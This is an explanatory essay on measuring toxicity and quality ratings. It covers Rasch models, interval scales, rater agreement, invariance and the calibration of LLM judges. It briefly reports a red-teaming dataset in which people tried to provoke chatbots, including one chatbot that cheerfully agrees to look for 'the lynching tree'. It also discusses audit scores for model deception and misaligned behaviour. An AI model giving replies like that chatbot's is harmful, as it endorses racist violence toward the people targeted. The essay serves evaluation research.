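Kennedy and colleagues describe the Rasch model as a way to turn ordinal ratings into a continuous interval scale. The argument is that if θ − δ has to reproduce the log odds of every answer, one can change the zero and the unit of the scores but not the relative sizes of the gaps between them. *Measurement and Mind* reports a proof of this by the psychometrician Gerhard Fischer, but objects that the proof concerns only the numbers in the model. Whether differences in the attribute itself are comparable is a separate, empirical question.

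In Ballou's more careful version of the argument, the latent scores form an interval scale if the answers have an additive structure before anyone fits a model and if the model's curve is also right. The cancellation axioms test for that structure. Ballou thinks real test data satisfy these conditions approximately at best, and that checks have little power because each person answers few questions. Kennedy's data have the same limitation, since most comments have only four raters.

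The psychometrician Andrew Kyngdon objected in 2008 that the Rasch model isn't an attempt at this kind of measurement at all. Measuring mass means using numbers to represent relations between objects, such as which of two stones tips a balance, whereas the Rasch model converts probabilities, which are already numbers, into other numbers. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), a reply that Borsboom co-wrote, concedes that a Rasch model that fits the data doesn't automatically represent relations in the world. But it argues that the model could in principle, depending on what counts as an empirical relation, which is an unsettled philosophical question.

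The reply seems right about ratings of texts. If 60% of readers would call comment A an insult and only 40% would call comment B a threat, that is a fact about the comments and their readers, and one can rank such facts. This is even clearer for an LLM judge whose probabilities are available, because a researcher can look up how likely each rating is. But these facts are about how readers or judges respond, so representing them correctly doesn't show that equal steps in the log odds of a response are equal steps in toxicity.

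*Measurement and Mind* illustrates the difference with a blood test in which a laboratory adds sodium citrate to a sample and measures the height of the sediment in millimetres. More sediment indicates more severe disease, but a drug that lowers it from 75 to 60 mm isn't necessarily more effective than one that lowers it from 65 to 55 mm. Using a different amount of citrate would also change the heights nonlinearly. Researchers can look for the same problem in ratings by scoring the same comments with two sets of questions. If a plot of one set of scores against the other is curved, at least one set of scores has unequal intervals.

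### The Rasch paradox

A Rasch model can estimate the distances between comments only if the answers are noisy. This is called the Rasch paradox, because less noise makes most kinds of measurement better. Suppose two comments are 0.1 and 5 logits above a question's difficulty. With the usual noise, the first gets a yes 52% of the time and the second 99% of the time, which shows that they are far apart. Without noise, both would always get a yes, so the answers to that question couldn't distinguish them.

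*Measurement and Mind* illustrates the paradox with a simulation. It starts with 1,000 imaginary people answering ten questions, where a person answers correctly if and only if their ability exceeds the question's difficulty. It then replaces an increasing share of the answers with random ones, from 5% to 100%, with 100 datasets at each level. A standard statistical test rejected the Rasch model when up to about 35% of the answers were random. From about 65% upward, the model appeared to fit perfectly, although the reliability of people's scores kept falling.

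If every answer is a coin toss, the Rasch model is exactly true, with all abilities and difficulties equal, so a good fit to such data isn't surprising. The results for datasets with 65% random answers are more worrying. If the random answers are coin tosses, everyone whose ability exceeds a question's difficulty has the same 67.5% chance of answering correctly, however large the difference. Under the Rasch model, this chance rises steadily with ability, yet the test usually failed to detect the discrepancy. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the answers contain information about distances. However, the simulation doesn't show that the attribute was merely ordinal, because every simulated person had a numerical ability.

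The paradox isn't a contradiction because, as with pairwise comparisons, reducing noise stretches the scale without changing the ratios between distances, as long as some noise remains. When raters are very consistent, a researcher needs more ratings to estimate those ratios, and without any noise, no number of ratings is enough. But, again as with comparisons, equal distances in logits are equal differences in toxicity only if the noise is the same size everywhere on the toxicity scale.

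### Different spacing with the same predictions

Like the Bradley-Terry model, the many-facet model can be rewritten in terms of strengths. With T = e^θ, D = e^δ, A = e^α and Hₖ = e^τₖ, it becomes

P(k) / P(k − 1) = T / (D × A × Hₖ)

The predictions are again identical, but the spacing isn't. The table applies the recoding to comments that Kennedy and colleagues scored:

| Comment | θ (logits) | T = e^θ |
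|---|---|---|
| A bisexual person offers to listen to someone who needs a friend | −2.99 | 0.05 |
| Someone is told to get a job and be a better person | −0.50 | 0.61 |
| A remark implies that being Arab explains bad behaviour | 0.90 | 2.46 |
| An immigrant is abused for not learning the language | 1.18 | 3.25 |
| A group is compared to cockroaches | 1.51 | 4.53 |
| A threat to hang someone, with a racial slur | 2.55 | 12.81 |
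| A call to deport or kill everyone from one group in a city | 2.69 | 14.73 |

In logits, the step from the advice about a job to the remark about Arabs (1.40) is larger than the step from the cockroach comparison to the threat (1.04). After the recoding, the second step (8.28) is more than four times the first (1.85). The recoding can also change which of two models has the higher average.

Like the exponential, any other recoding that preserves the order will fit equally well if one adjusts the model's formula to match. In 1975 the psychometrician Frederic Lord recoded an ability scale with a cubic polynomial and saw no firm basis for preferring either version. Some psychometricians conclude that item response scores are only ordinal.

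Ballou disagrees, and gives the example of a firm that rotates thirty workers among thirty machines and records only the daily output of each pair. A measurement theorist finds that the outputs have an additive structure and derives a productivity score for each worker. Later an engineer with a stopwatch finds that output is the share of time a worker spends working multiplied by the share of time the machine runs, and proposes the first share as the measure of productivity. The theorist's score is the logarithm of the engineer's. Both are legitimate interval scales, but they measure different properties, and the firm has to decide which property it cares about.

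If the ratings really have an additive structure, logits are therefore more than ordinal. They form an interval scale of how a text shifts the log odds of readers' answers. Calling this an interval scale of hatefulness goes too far, because the ratings support T equally well. To choose between them, researchers would need an equivalent of the engineer's stopwatch. For toxicity, this might be the number of readers who leave a discussion. Ballou considers a similar approach for exams, valuing each score by its effect on later earnings or education. He doubts that it would work, partly because the relationship would differ from one outcome to another.

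### What the choice of scale does to schools and teachers

Many American school systems have judged teachers and schools by "value-added" scores, which measure how much their students improve. Comparing these scores assumes that a five-point gain means the same for weak and strong students. Results from item response scales are often hard to reconcile with this assumption. On a 1981 test of mathematical computation, the average student gained 186 points between first and second grade and none between eleventh and twelfth.

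One reason may be that the Rasch model requires the same increase in ability to master an easy question as a hard one. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 90% always takes 4.4 logits. Ballou described two students who can each answer two of seven questions. One student's questions cover simple addition and subtraction, while the other's include fractions, polynomials and solid geometry. He asked 108 faculty members and graduate students which student would have to learn more mathematics to answer all seven. Only 15 said the amounts were equal, as the model implies, while 47 chose the student with the harder set. Similarly, on the hate speech scale, raising the chance of a hateful answer to a yes-or-no question from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 logits whether the question is about insults or genocide.

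Ballou then recoded the mathematics scores of 98,760 students so that the median student gained about the same amount in every grade. The recoding was only slightly curved, and he thinks few researchers would find it extreme. To keep their rank between second and third grade, students at the 90th percentile had to gain 0.95 times as much as students at the 10th percentile on the original scale, but 7.9 times as much on the new one. A teacher with many strong students could therefore look much better or worse depending on the scale.

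In another district, Ballou compared a conventional value-added score for 237 teachers with one that used only the order of students' results. If the top quarter of teachers had received a bonus, 47 of the 59 winners would have been the same under both methods. Three teachers were in the top quarter by one method and the bottom quarter by the other. These differences come partly from the scale and partly from the ordinal method giving less weight to a few very large gains.

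Developers face the same problem when they compare training methods on models that start at different levels of toxicity. If one method lowers a model's average from 3 to 2 logits and another lowers a different model's average from 0 to −1, the reductions are equal in logits. But after exponentiation, the first reduction is about 20 times as large if each model's outputs all score close to its average. Developers can avoid this problem by applying both methods to the same starting model, provided every output then scores lower with one method than with the other.

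## Whether a score means the same across human raters and contexts

The methods described so far can at best produce equal intervals for one rater, or for a group whose members a model treats as alike. Developers usually pool many people's ratings of texts from many settings. The pooled score has a single meaning only if all the raters apply the same standard to the same attribute, and the usual evidence that they do is an agreement statistic.

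### What agreement statistics measure

Suppose two raters score the toxicity of five comments from 1 to 7:

| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Comment 4 | Comment 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Rater B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The two sets of ratings have a correlation of 1, yet the raters disagree about every comment. A has the higher severity, meaning a higher bar for giving the next category up. A filter that removes every comment rated 4 or higher would remove two comments using A's ratings and four using B's.

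The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the comments themselves. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, compare a version for consistency with one for absolute agreement:

consistency = V(comments) / [V(comments) + V(noise)]

absolute agreement = V(comments) / [V(comments) + V(raters) + V(noise)]

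V(raters) is the variance of the raters' average levels. In the example, V(comments) is 2.5, V(raters) is 2 and there is no noise, so consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 2.5 / 4.5 = 0.56. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both, because a gap between them reveals a systematic difference between raters. Consistency is enough for ranking texts by their average ratings if the same people rate all of them. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out that selecting everything above a preset score requires absolute agreement.

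Another common statistic is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement people show with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

The interval version of Krippendorff's alpha defines disagreement as the average squared difference between two ratings. A and B differ by 2 on every comment, so their observed disagreement is 4. The average squared difference between two ratings drawn at random from all ten is 6.67, so alpha is 1 − 4/6.67 = 0.40.

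The interval version of Krippendorff's alpha squares the differences between ratings, which treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7. Alpha doesn't test this assumption, because the analyst chooses how to count differences before calculating it. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which four observers sort items into categories numbered 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 if every mismatch counts equally, 0.815 in the ordinal version, 0.849 in the interval version and 0.797 in the ratio version. The highest value doesn't identify the correct scale type. If we renumber the categories 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10, the interval version rises to 0.92. The observers never disagreed about category 5, so renumbering it as 10 makes their disagreements about the other categories look smaller by comparison.

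Agreement also depends on which texts people rate. If the noise has a variance of 1, consistency is 0.8 for a set of comments with a variance of 4, but only 0.2 for a set with a variance of 0.25. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) fixed a simulated judge's error rate at 4.72% and found that a related coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. Low agreement on a set of uniformly mild comments is therefore weak evidence that the raters are careless.

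### Why raters disagree

Two people may give a comment different toxicity ratings because of noise, such as a lapse of attention. They may see the same toxicity but differ in severity, or in how much of the scale they use. Or they may have different ideas of what toxicity is. For a rater j who differs from others only in the first two ways, one can write

rating = aⱼ + bⱼθ + noise

where θ is the comment's toxicity, aⱼ reflects the rater's general level and bⱼ how widely they spread their ratings. If raters have different ideas of toxicity, no single θ applies to all of them.

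| Source of disagreement | If the same people rate again | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Their ratings change | Averaging more ratings |
| Severity or use of the scale | They keep the same order as one another, with different numbers | Rescaling each rater's scores |
| Different ideas of the attribute | They keep ordering the comments differently from one another | Defining the attribute more narrowly, or reporting groups separately |

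Averaging ratings hides raters' different ideas of toxicity. Suppose 70% of raters care most about crude language and give an insult a 5 and a veiled threat a 2, while the other 30% do the reverse. The insult averages 4.1 and the threat 2.9. If the two groups were the same size, both texts would average 3.5. The score therefore depends on who is in the pool, and adding more raters from the same pool won't change that.

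Most datasets contain only one rating per person per text, which makes it hard to tell noise from a sincere difference of opinion.

### Standardising each rater's scores

The simplest correction for severity is to standardise each rater's scores, as Yvette Graham and colleagues did with translation ratings. This removes the difference between A and B, who both end up with scores of −1.26, −0.63, 0, 0.63 and 1.26.

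Standardising each rater's scores fails if the raters saw different texts. Suppose two raters with identical standards each rate three comments, with toxicities of 1, 2 and 3 for the first rater and 3, 4 and 5 for the second. They give the same raw rating to a comment with a toxicity of 3, but standardising turns it into +1 for the first rater and −1 for the second. Similarly, if one group rated only an old model's outputs and another group only a new model's, standardising would erase any average difference between the models. Assigning texts to raters at random helps, provided each rater sees enough of them. The item response models described earlier can estimate each rater's severity even when the texts differ, if enough of the ratings overlap.

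Standardising also assumes that raters differ only by a linear recoding. A rater who reserves 7 for threats of murder but otherwise rates like everyone else doesn't fit that assumption. Standardising sets every rater's average to zero, so it removes overall differences between them, whatever the cause. Someone who has received years of abuse may rate comments higher because they recognise more of the harm, and standardising removes this difference as if it only reflected how they use the scale.

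### Anchoring vignettes

Another approach is to have everyone rate a few fixed examples. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people, for surveys in which respondents rate themselves. Chinese respondents had reported having more say in politics than Mexican respondents, but the order reversed once King and colleagues compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the people in the vignettes.

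For toxicity, the vignettes could be a mild comment P and an abusive comment Q. Suppose one rater gives P a 2, Q a 5 and a new comment a 4, while another gives them 3, 7 and 5. Their numbers differ, but both raters place the new comment between P and Q. It is 67% of the way from P to Q for the first rater and 50% for the second, but as with any pair of reference texts, these positions are comparable only if the intervals on each rater's scale are equal.

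The method depends on two assumptions. Raters must use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for everything else, which is plausible when both are comments in the same batch. They must also see the same level of toxicity in each vignette, because the correction treats any difference in vignette ratings as a difference in severity. If P contains a joke that one group finds harmless and another finds threatening, the correction shifts all of the second group's ratings, even though the groups disagree only about P.

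### Toxicity ratings by three groups of raters

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three groups of Americans rate the same 25,500 news comments. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and the control group as neither. Each comment received five ratings from each group, on a scale of "very toxic", "toxic", "unsure" and "not toxic". The raters also judged whether it contained an identity attack, an insult, profanity or a threat. An odds ratio below 1 means that the control group applied the label less readily than the other group:

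| Label | Control group compared with LGBTQ group | Control group compared with African American group |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

Most of these differences are small. If the LGBTQ group called 20% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 0.957 would put the control group at 19.3%. But an odds ratio describes the overall difference in severity, and groups that are equally severe overall can still disagree about particular comments. For about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating of the African American or LGBTQ group differed from the control group's by at least one point. These differences went in both directions about equally often, so they nearly cancelled out in the overall comparison.

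Some of that 12% must be due to chance. If each rater is equally likely to call a comment "toxic" or "not toxic", two sets of five raters from the same population will differ by at least a point 11% of the time. Most comments probably divide people less than that, so chance is unlikely to explain all the differences. Comments with a large gap between rater groups mentioned identity groups more often (71%, against about 50% of comments with no gap), as expected if group membership matters. But such comments might also divide people within each rater group. Ratings from a second set of five raters from the same groups would show how much of the disagreement is stable.

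The same caution applies to the most striking examples. One comment noted that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called it toxic and none of the control raters did. Goyal and colleagues chose such examples from the 100 comments with the largest gaps between groups. If, for a fifth of the 25,500 comments, every rater were equally likely to answer toxic or not toxic, about ten comments would split two given groups five to nothing by chance.

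### Safety ratings in the DICES dataset

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more ratings per text. They had 123 Americans each judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They discarded the ratings of 19 people, for example because they had rushed or had always given the same answer. They counted a conversation as unsafe for a rater if that rater answered yes to at least one of 16 questions, on topics such as dangerous content, bias and misinformation.

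That rule affects severity. If a rater accidentally answers yes to 2% of questions, 28% of safe conversations will count as unsafe. Another 990 conversations in the dataset have 24 questions each, which would raise the figure to 38%. A higher rate of "unsafe" in one part of the data may therefore come from the number of questions asked.

Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority vote for 34% of them. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" for 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened for 4%. Noise alone would be unlikely to produce such an imbalance. The experts may have had a lower threshold for calling a conversation unsafe. If so, counting a conversation as unsafe when, say, a third of the crowd calls it unsafe would bring the labels closer together. The experts may also have recognised harms that most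 people missed, and changing the cutoff would not fix that.

In these data, which group agrees most depends on how agreement is measured. Latine raters agreed most on a measure of inter-rater reliability, but White raters had the largest share of people choosing the most popular answer. The two measures can differ because a group that almost always answers "safe" will have large majorities, but much of that agreement would occur by chance.

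Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed all 1,340 conversations and 252 raters with an ordinal regression that allowed for differences between individual raters and conversations. Ratings did not clearly vary by race alone, but they did for some combinations of race and gender. East Asian women, for example, were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation as unsafe. Age also had a strong effect in the regression, about 35% per generation, but the paper's text and a figure caption give opposite directions.

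Differences on a single conversation could be much larger. In one, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will wait. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters (an odds ratio of about 4). Homan and colleagues picked the conversation as an illustration, so it isn't typical. But it shows why correcting for severity can't replace looking at the content. The groups' average ratings were similar, so shifting all of one group's ratings to equalize the averages would hardly change the gap on this conversation.

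Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. A simple remedy would be to have the same people rate a sample of conversations again a few weeks later.

### When more than one rating is correct

A single rater can also consider several ratings of the same text reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study such cases in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks force the rater to pick one rating, and that choice may reflect how the rater usually resolves doubt rather than what they think of the text.

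Suppose 30% of people think a comment is definitely toxic, 30% think it definitely isn't, and 40% think either answer is reasonable. If the people in doubt choose "toxic" 80% of the time, the comment's score is 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.62. If they choose it 20% of the time, the score is 0.38, even though nobody's opinion of the comment has changed. Rescaling can't reliably remove this difference, because its size depends on how many people are in doubt about each comment.

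*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes this in two steps. Its model starts with the answers people would endorse on careful reflection, then adds random errors, and then the pressure to pick one answer. Recovering the original views from forced choices requires knowing how people choose when in doubt, which can't be learned from the choices themselves. The model also assumes that everyone errs and resolves doubt in the same way, but groups may differ in both.

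Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to select every answer they find reasonable. In the example, 70% of raters would then include "toxic", whichever answer they would give if forced to choose one. The format also affects which LLM judge seems best. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the judge chosen using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen using the fuller answers.

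### Testing invariance

An instrument has measurement invariance across groups or contexts if texts with the same amount of the attribute get the same distribution of ratings everywhere:

P(rating | θ, context) = P(rating | θ)

Psychologists usually test this across groups of people with a set of questions, modelling each answer as ν + λθ + noise. The intercept ν is the average answer when θ is zero, and the loading λ is how strongly the answer responds to θ. They then require more and more of the model to be the same in every group:

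| Level of invariance | What is equal across groups | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which attribute | No numerical comparison |
| Weak | Also the loadings | Comparing differences within one group with differences within another |
| Strong | Also the intercepts | Comparing the groups' averages |
| Strict | Also the amount of noise | Comparing how precisely the questions work |

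Equal loadings give the groups a common unit, and equal intercepts give them a common zero. But the usual version of the model assumes the answers are equally spaced, so the test can't establish that they are.

Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, applied these tests to 170 people who answered questions about one hateful and one neutral post. Between people under and over 33, only strict invariance failed, which gives no reason to doubt a comparison of averages. However, 143 of the 170 were in the younger group, leaving too few older people to rule out much. Between more and less conscientious people, strong invariance failed for questions about violence, but only barely (p = 0.047) and in one of many tests. A failure of strict invariance alone shows only that the amount of unexplained variation differs between groups, though Sang and Stanton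 interpret their results as a sign that older and younger people hold different beliefs about such posts.

Differential item functioning means that a single question lacks invariance. For example, if the yes-or-no question "Is this comment a threat?" follows the Rasch model with a difficulty of 0, a comment with a toxicity score of 1 logit gets a yes 73% of the time. But players on a gaming forum might be so used to hearing "I'll kill you" that the question's difficulty there is 1. An equally toxic comment would then get a yes only 50% of the time.

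To detect this, analysts compare comments that have the same toxicity according to the other questions, so the method finds only questions that behave differently from the rest. If all the questions became one logit more difficult on the gaming forum, none would stand out, and the forum's comments would score one logit lower on toxicity. Anchoring vignettes have a similar weakness because they also require something known to stay the same.

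### The same sentence in different settings

When a sentence gets a lower toxicity score in a new setting, either its toxicity has changed or the instrument has.

| Setting | Why the toxicity may have changed | How the instrument may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Joke: "You're an idiot" between friends | Neither friend takes offence | Raters miss the joke because they see only the sentence |
| Quotation: someone repeats an insult to condemn it | The speaker rejects the insult | Raters react to the quoted words |
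| Dialect: a word that is friendly among its speakers | Outsiders may use it as an insult | Raters who don't speak the dialect misread it |
| Another language | The translation is ruder or politer | Raters have a different bar for "toxic" |
| Medical consultation: "Your drinking is killing you" | The patient has asked for advice | Raters imagine a stranger saying it |

Whether a score means the same across contexts depends partly on how the attribute is defined. Jigsaw defines toxicity by whether the audience would leave, so "You're an idiot" is less toxic as a joke between friends than between strangers, and an instrument that scores both alike is wrong about at least one. If a developer defines toxicity as the presence of insulting words, the joke is just as toxic and the scores should match. Formality depends less on the audience if it is defined by word choice, since "You're an idiot"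 is informal in both settings.

Once researchers have fixed the definition of toxicity, they can ask one group of raters to judge a sentence alone and another to judge it in its setting, drawing both groups from the intended audience. If seeing the setting lowers the average rating from 5 to 2, and the definition includes the audience, then the sentence-only rating overstates the toxicity.

In Goyal and colleagues' data, one commenter objects to what they call "'he did this because he is gay' bigotry". Four of the five control raters called the comment toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did, and Perspective scored it 0.77. The control raters most likely reacted to the quoted prejudice rather than to the objection, although five raters per group is a very small sample.

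Goyal and colleagues cite earlier findings that Perspective is more likely to give high toxicity scores to comments in African American English, and that it scored harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic more often than tweets by known white supremacists. It is hard to believe that the drag queens' tweets were actually more toxic, so the second finding almost certainly reflects an error in Perspective's scoring.

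Scores are harder to compare across languages. As noted earlier, Perspective gives German tweets higher toxicity scores than their English translations, but a translation can lose some of the rudeness. Addressing a stranger with the familiar "du" instead of the polite "Sie" can be an insult that disappears in English. Bilingual raters could judge both versions, and if they found them equally toxic, the gap in scores would come from Perspective itself.

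### Linking two scales

If two instruments measure the same attribute on different interval scales, texts that both have scored can link them. Suppose an old classifier gives three comments 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a new one gives them 30, 45 and 60. Then

new score = 50 × old score + 20

and an old score of 0.7 corresponds to a new score of 55. Two shared comments are enough to calculate such a line, and every additional one tests it. If a fourth comment has an old score of 0.9, its new score should be 65. A score of 80 would mean that at least one scale has unequal intervals, that the classifiers measure different attributes, or that this particular comment works differently in one of them. With real scores, the analyst also has to allow for noise.

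One can always fit a curve to the points instead of a line. The curve converts scores from one scale to the other and preserves their order, but it does not show which scale, if either, has equal intervals. The conversion also holds only for the kinds of text used to fit it, so a formula based on English news comments may be wrong for German tweets.

A toxicity score of 0.7 and a formality score of 0.7 don't represent equal amounts, just as a length of 0.7 metres and a weight of 0.7 kilograms don't. Standardising both scores doesn't make the amounts comparable. If a text is one standard deviation above average in both toxicity and formality, that describes its position in a particular collection, and adding a thousand insults to the collection would change that position.

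Two attributes can share a unit only through a third attribute that depends on both. In the conjoint measurement example, wording and context shared a unit because both contributed to toxicity. A company could likewise ask how much extra formality would make up for a slightly ruder reply to a customer. If the answers satisfied the cancellation axioms, toxicity and formality would share a unit, but it would be a unit of suitability for that company's customers.

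## Whether language models used as judges share the human scale

Laboratories now use LLM judges for much of their scoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes an automated audit. An investigator model tests the model in about 4,100 simulated situations. A judge, Claude Mythos 5, then scores the transcripts on several dozen attributes, including sycophancy, deception of users and "misaligned behavior", a catch-all for concerning actions. Anthropic concludes from the average scores that Mythos 5.1 is slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on misaligned behavior but better than Mythos 5. In July 2026, Anthropic had called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date based on such scores.

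Anthropic warns that the absolute values are often hard to interpret, partly because they depend on the mix of situations, but considers the scores "valuable primarily for comparing models". Comparing averages also requires assumptions. In the card, lower numbers mean a lower "rate or severity" of a behaviour, and an average can't separate the two. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10. A model averages 1.4 if 40% of its transcripts score 2 and the rest score 1. If 4% score 10 and the rest score 1, the average is 1.36, which looks slightly better. Calling it better assumes that one transcript going from 1 to 10 is no worse than nine transcripts going from 1 to 2.

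The comparison also assumes that the judge applies the same standard to every model's transcripts. Readers can tell how bad a score of 1.4 is only if it means the same thing from the judge as it would from a person.

### The right order at the wrong level

In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared LLM judges with American workers who rated AI answers to tasks from occupations they had experience in. The workers gave 45,796 ratings on a nine-point scale, where 1 means that an answer needs complete rework, 7 that it is just good enough to use without edits, and 9 that it is superior. Answers rated 7 or higher count as acceptable. On 4,501 of these ratings, Lyu and Thompson tested 33 judge configurations, which combined models from six families with different prompts, settings and training.

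Most of the judges matched the workers' ordering of answers better than chance. For each pair of answers to the same task with different worker ratings, a judge got one point for choosing the same order as the workers and half a point for a tie, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. Of the 33 configurations, 25 reached at least 0.60, and the best reached 0.658. Even the best result is modest, because a simple regression on the words in each answer, trained on other workers' ratings, reached 0.643.

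The judges disagreed far more about how good the answers were:

| Rater | Average rating compared with workers | Share of answers rated acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| A fine-tuned judge | +1.21 | about 90% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Workers | 0 | 61.1% |

Opus 4.7 and the fine-tuned judge ordered pairs about equally well (0.595 and 0.596), although their average ratings differed by 4.4 points on a scale that spans eight. GPT-OSS-120B's average rating was almost right, but its ratings clustered near the cutoff, so its acceptance rate was 17 percentage points too high. Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly every answer the same rating.

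Lyu and Thompson explain why a correct order can't prevent such errors. In their example, a worker rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is identical, but the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none. More generally, one can replace each score x for task t with

x′ = aₜx + bₜ, with aₜ > 0

This never changes the order of the answers to a task, but changing bₜ can give the task any average. A judge could therefore rank the answers to every task perfectly and still be wrong about which tasks or occupations AI handles well.

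Equal intervals wouldn't solve this. The judge's ratings in the example are the worker's minus four, so if one set forms an interval scale, the other does too, but with a different zero. If aₜ and bₜ vary from task to task, no single formula converts one rater's scores into the other's. The real data contain more than 7,000 pairs of tasks with this problem. In each pair, a judge agreed with the workers about the order of the answers to each task, but the workers' average was higher for one task and the judge's was higher for the other, by at least 0.6 points both times.

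These errors affect conclusions about whole occupations. By the workers' ratings, most of the sampled answers were acceptable in 68.7% of 307 occupations, while by Opus 4.7's ratings this was true in 0.3%. In 30.9% of the occupations, GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the workers about whether most answers were acceptable. Assuming that most answers were acceptable in every occupation would have contradicted the workers' ratings in 31.3%.

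Each answer has only one worker rating, so some of the disagreement comes from the workers. But random errors by individual workers would largely cancel out in an average over 4,501 ratings, so they can't explain a gap of three points. Lyu and Thompson say they don't claim that the nine-point scale is an interval scale. The averages in the table therefore depend on an untested assumption that the steps are equal, but the range from 3.0% to 97.9% is valid even if the scale is only ordinal.

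### What calibration can repair

A developer with some human ratings can try to correct a judge that scores too high or too low on average. Lyu and Thompson used isotonic regression, which maps each judge score to the average worker rating for answers with that score, adjusted so that a higher score never maps to a lower rating. For the 32 judge configurations that had scored nearly all the answers, this brought every judge's average to within 0.003 points of the workers' average on tasks left out of the fitting.

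Calibration did not make the judges much better at telling good answers from bad ones. The calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual worker ratings. Because each answer had only one rating, nobody can tell how much of the remaining variance is noise in the workers' ratings.

Correcting the average also left the acceptable share wrong, by 10.7 percentage points for the median judge. Suppose workers rate the answers with a certain judge score 6.8 on average, but rate 60% of them at or above the acceptability cutoff of 7. Calibration assigns all of these answers 6.8, so they all count as unacceptable. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly reduced the error in the overall share to at most 0.1 percentage points, but predicting the same probability for every answer, without a judge, did too. A correct overall share is therefore not evidence that the judge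 can distinguish acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

Combining a judge's scores for all answers with worker ratings for a few could also reduce the number of human ratings needed, but Lyu and Thompson found little benefit. If the scores explain 8.5% of the variance, a simple correction of this kind can shrink the standard error by at most 1 − √(1 − 0.085), or 4.3%.

None of this tests whether the intervals are equal. Calibration fits the judge's scores to the numbers on the workers' scale, so any unequal gaps between the workers' nine categories remain in the corrected scores.

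### Marking answers on a curve

One change made a judge better at ordering answers and worse at comparing tasks. A fine-tuned judge first rated answers one at a time. With the same model, Lyu and Thompson then showed it all the answers to a task together, usually five, along with some rated examples:

| | One at a time | Together, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs of answers | 0.596 | 0.658 |
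| Rank correlation with workers, single answers | 0.214 | 0.263 |
| Correlation with workers, task averages | 0.215 | 0.096 |
| Correlation with workers, occupation averages | 0.254 | 0.087 |
| Average rating compared with workers | +1.21 | −0.65 |

The same reversal occurred on another set of tasks and workers, judged by criteria fixed in advance. A likely reason is that the judge began to mark on a curve when it rated the answers together. An answer's rank within its group then accounted for 90% of the variation in ratings within tasks, up from 69%. If the best of five bad answers gets nearly the same rating as the best of five good ones, we can learn little about a task from its average rating. Parducci's raters behaved similarly, spreading the categories over whatever they saw.

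This finding comes from one fine-tuned model. The new prompt also included fewer questions about each answer, so grouping may not be the only cause. In models without fine-tuning, the effects on task and occupation averages were small and inconsistent. The workers' averages are also unreliable. When the researchers split each occupation's ratings in half, the estimated reliability was only 0.09.

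### Hate speech ratings by nine models

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate 5,990 comments using the ten-question hate speech instrument that Kennedy and colleagues had developed with human raters. A Rasch model fitted to the language models' answers alone put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

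The spacing of the questions matched less well. Relative to one another, the questions about respect, attacks and insults lay about as far apart as on the human scale, but those about dehumanising a group, violence and genocide lay much further apart than on the human scale. Less noise in the models' answers can't explain this, because it would have stretched all the gaps by the same factor. Since the gaps were stretched unevenly, the two scales can't both have equal intervals for the same attribute. The models may also have interpreted some questions differently from people. In the disagreements that Sachdeva and Boudol examined, the models tended to take the severe questions more literally than people did, but applied the general label "hate speech" more broadly.

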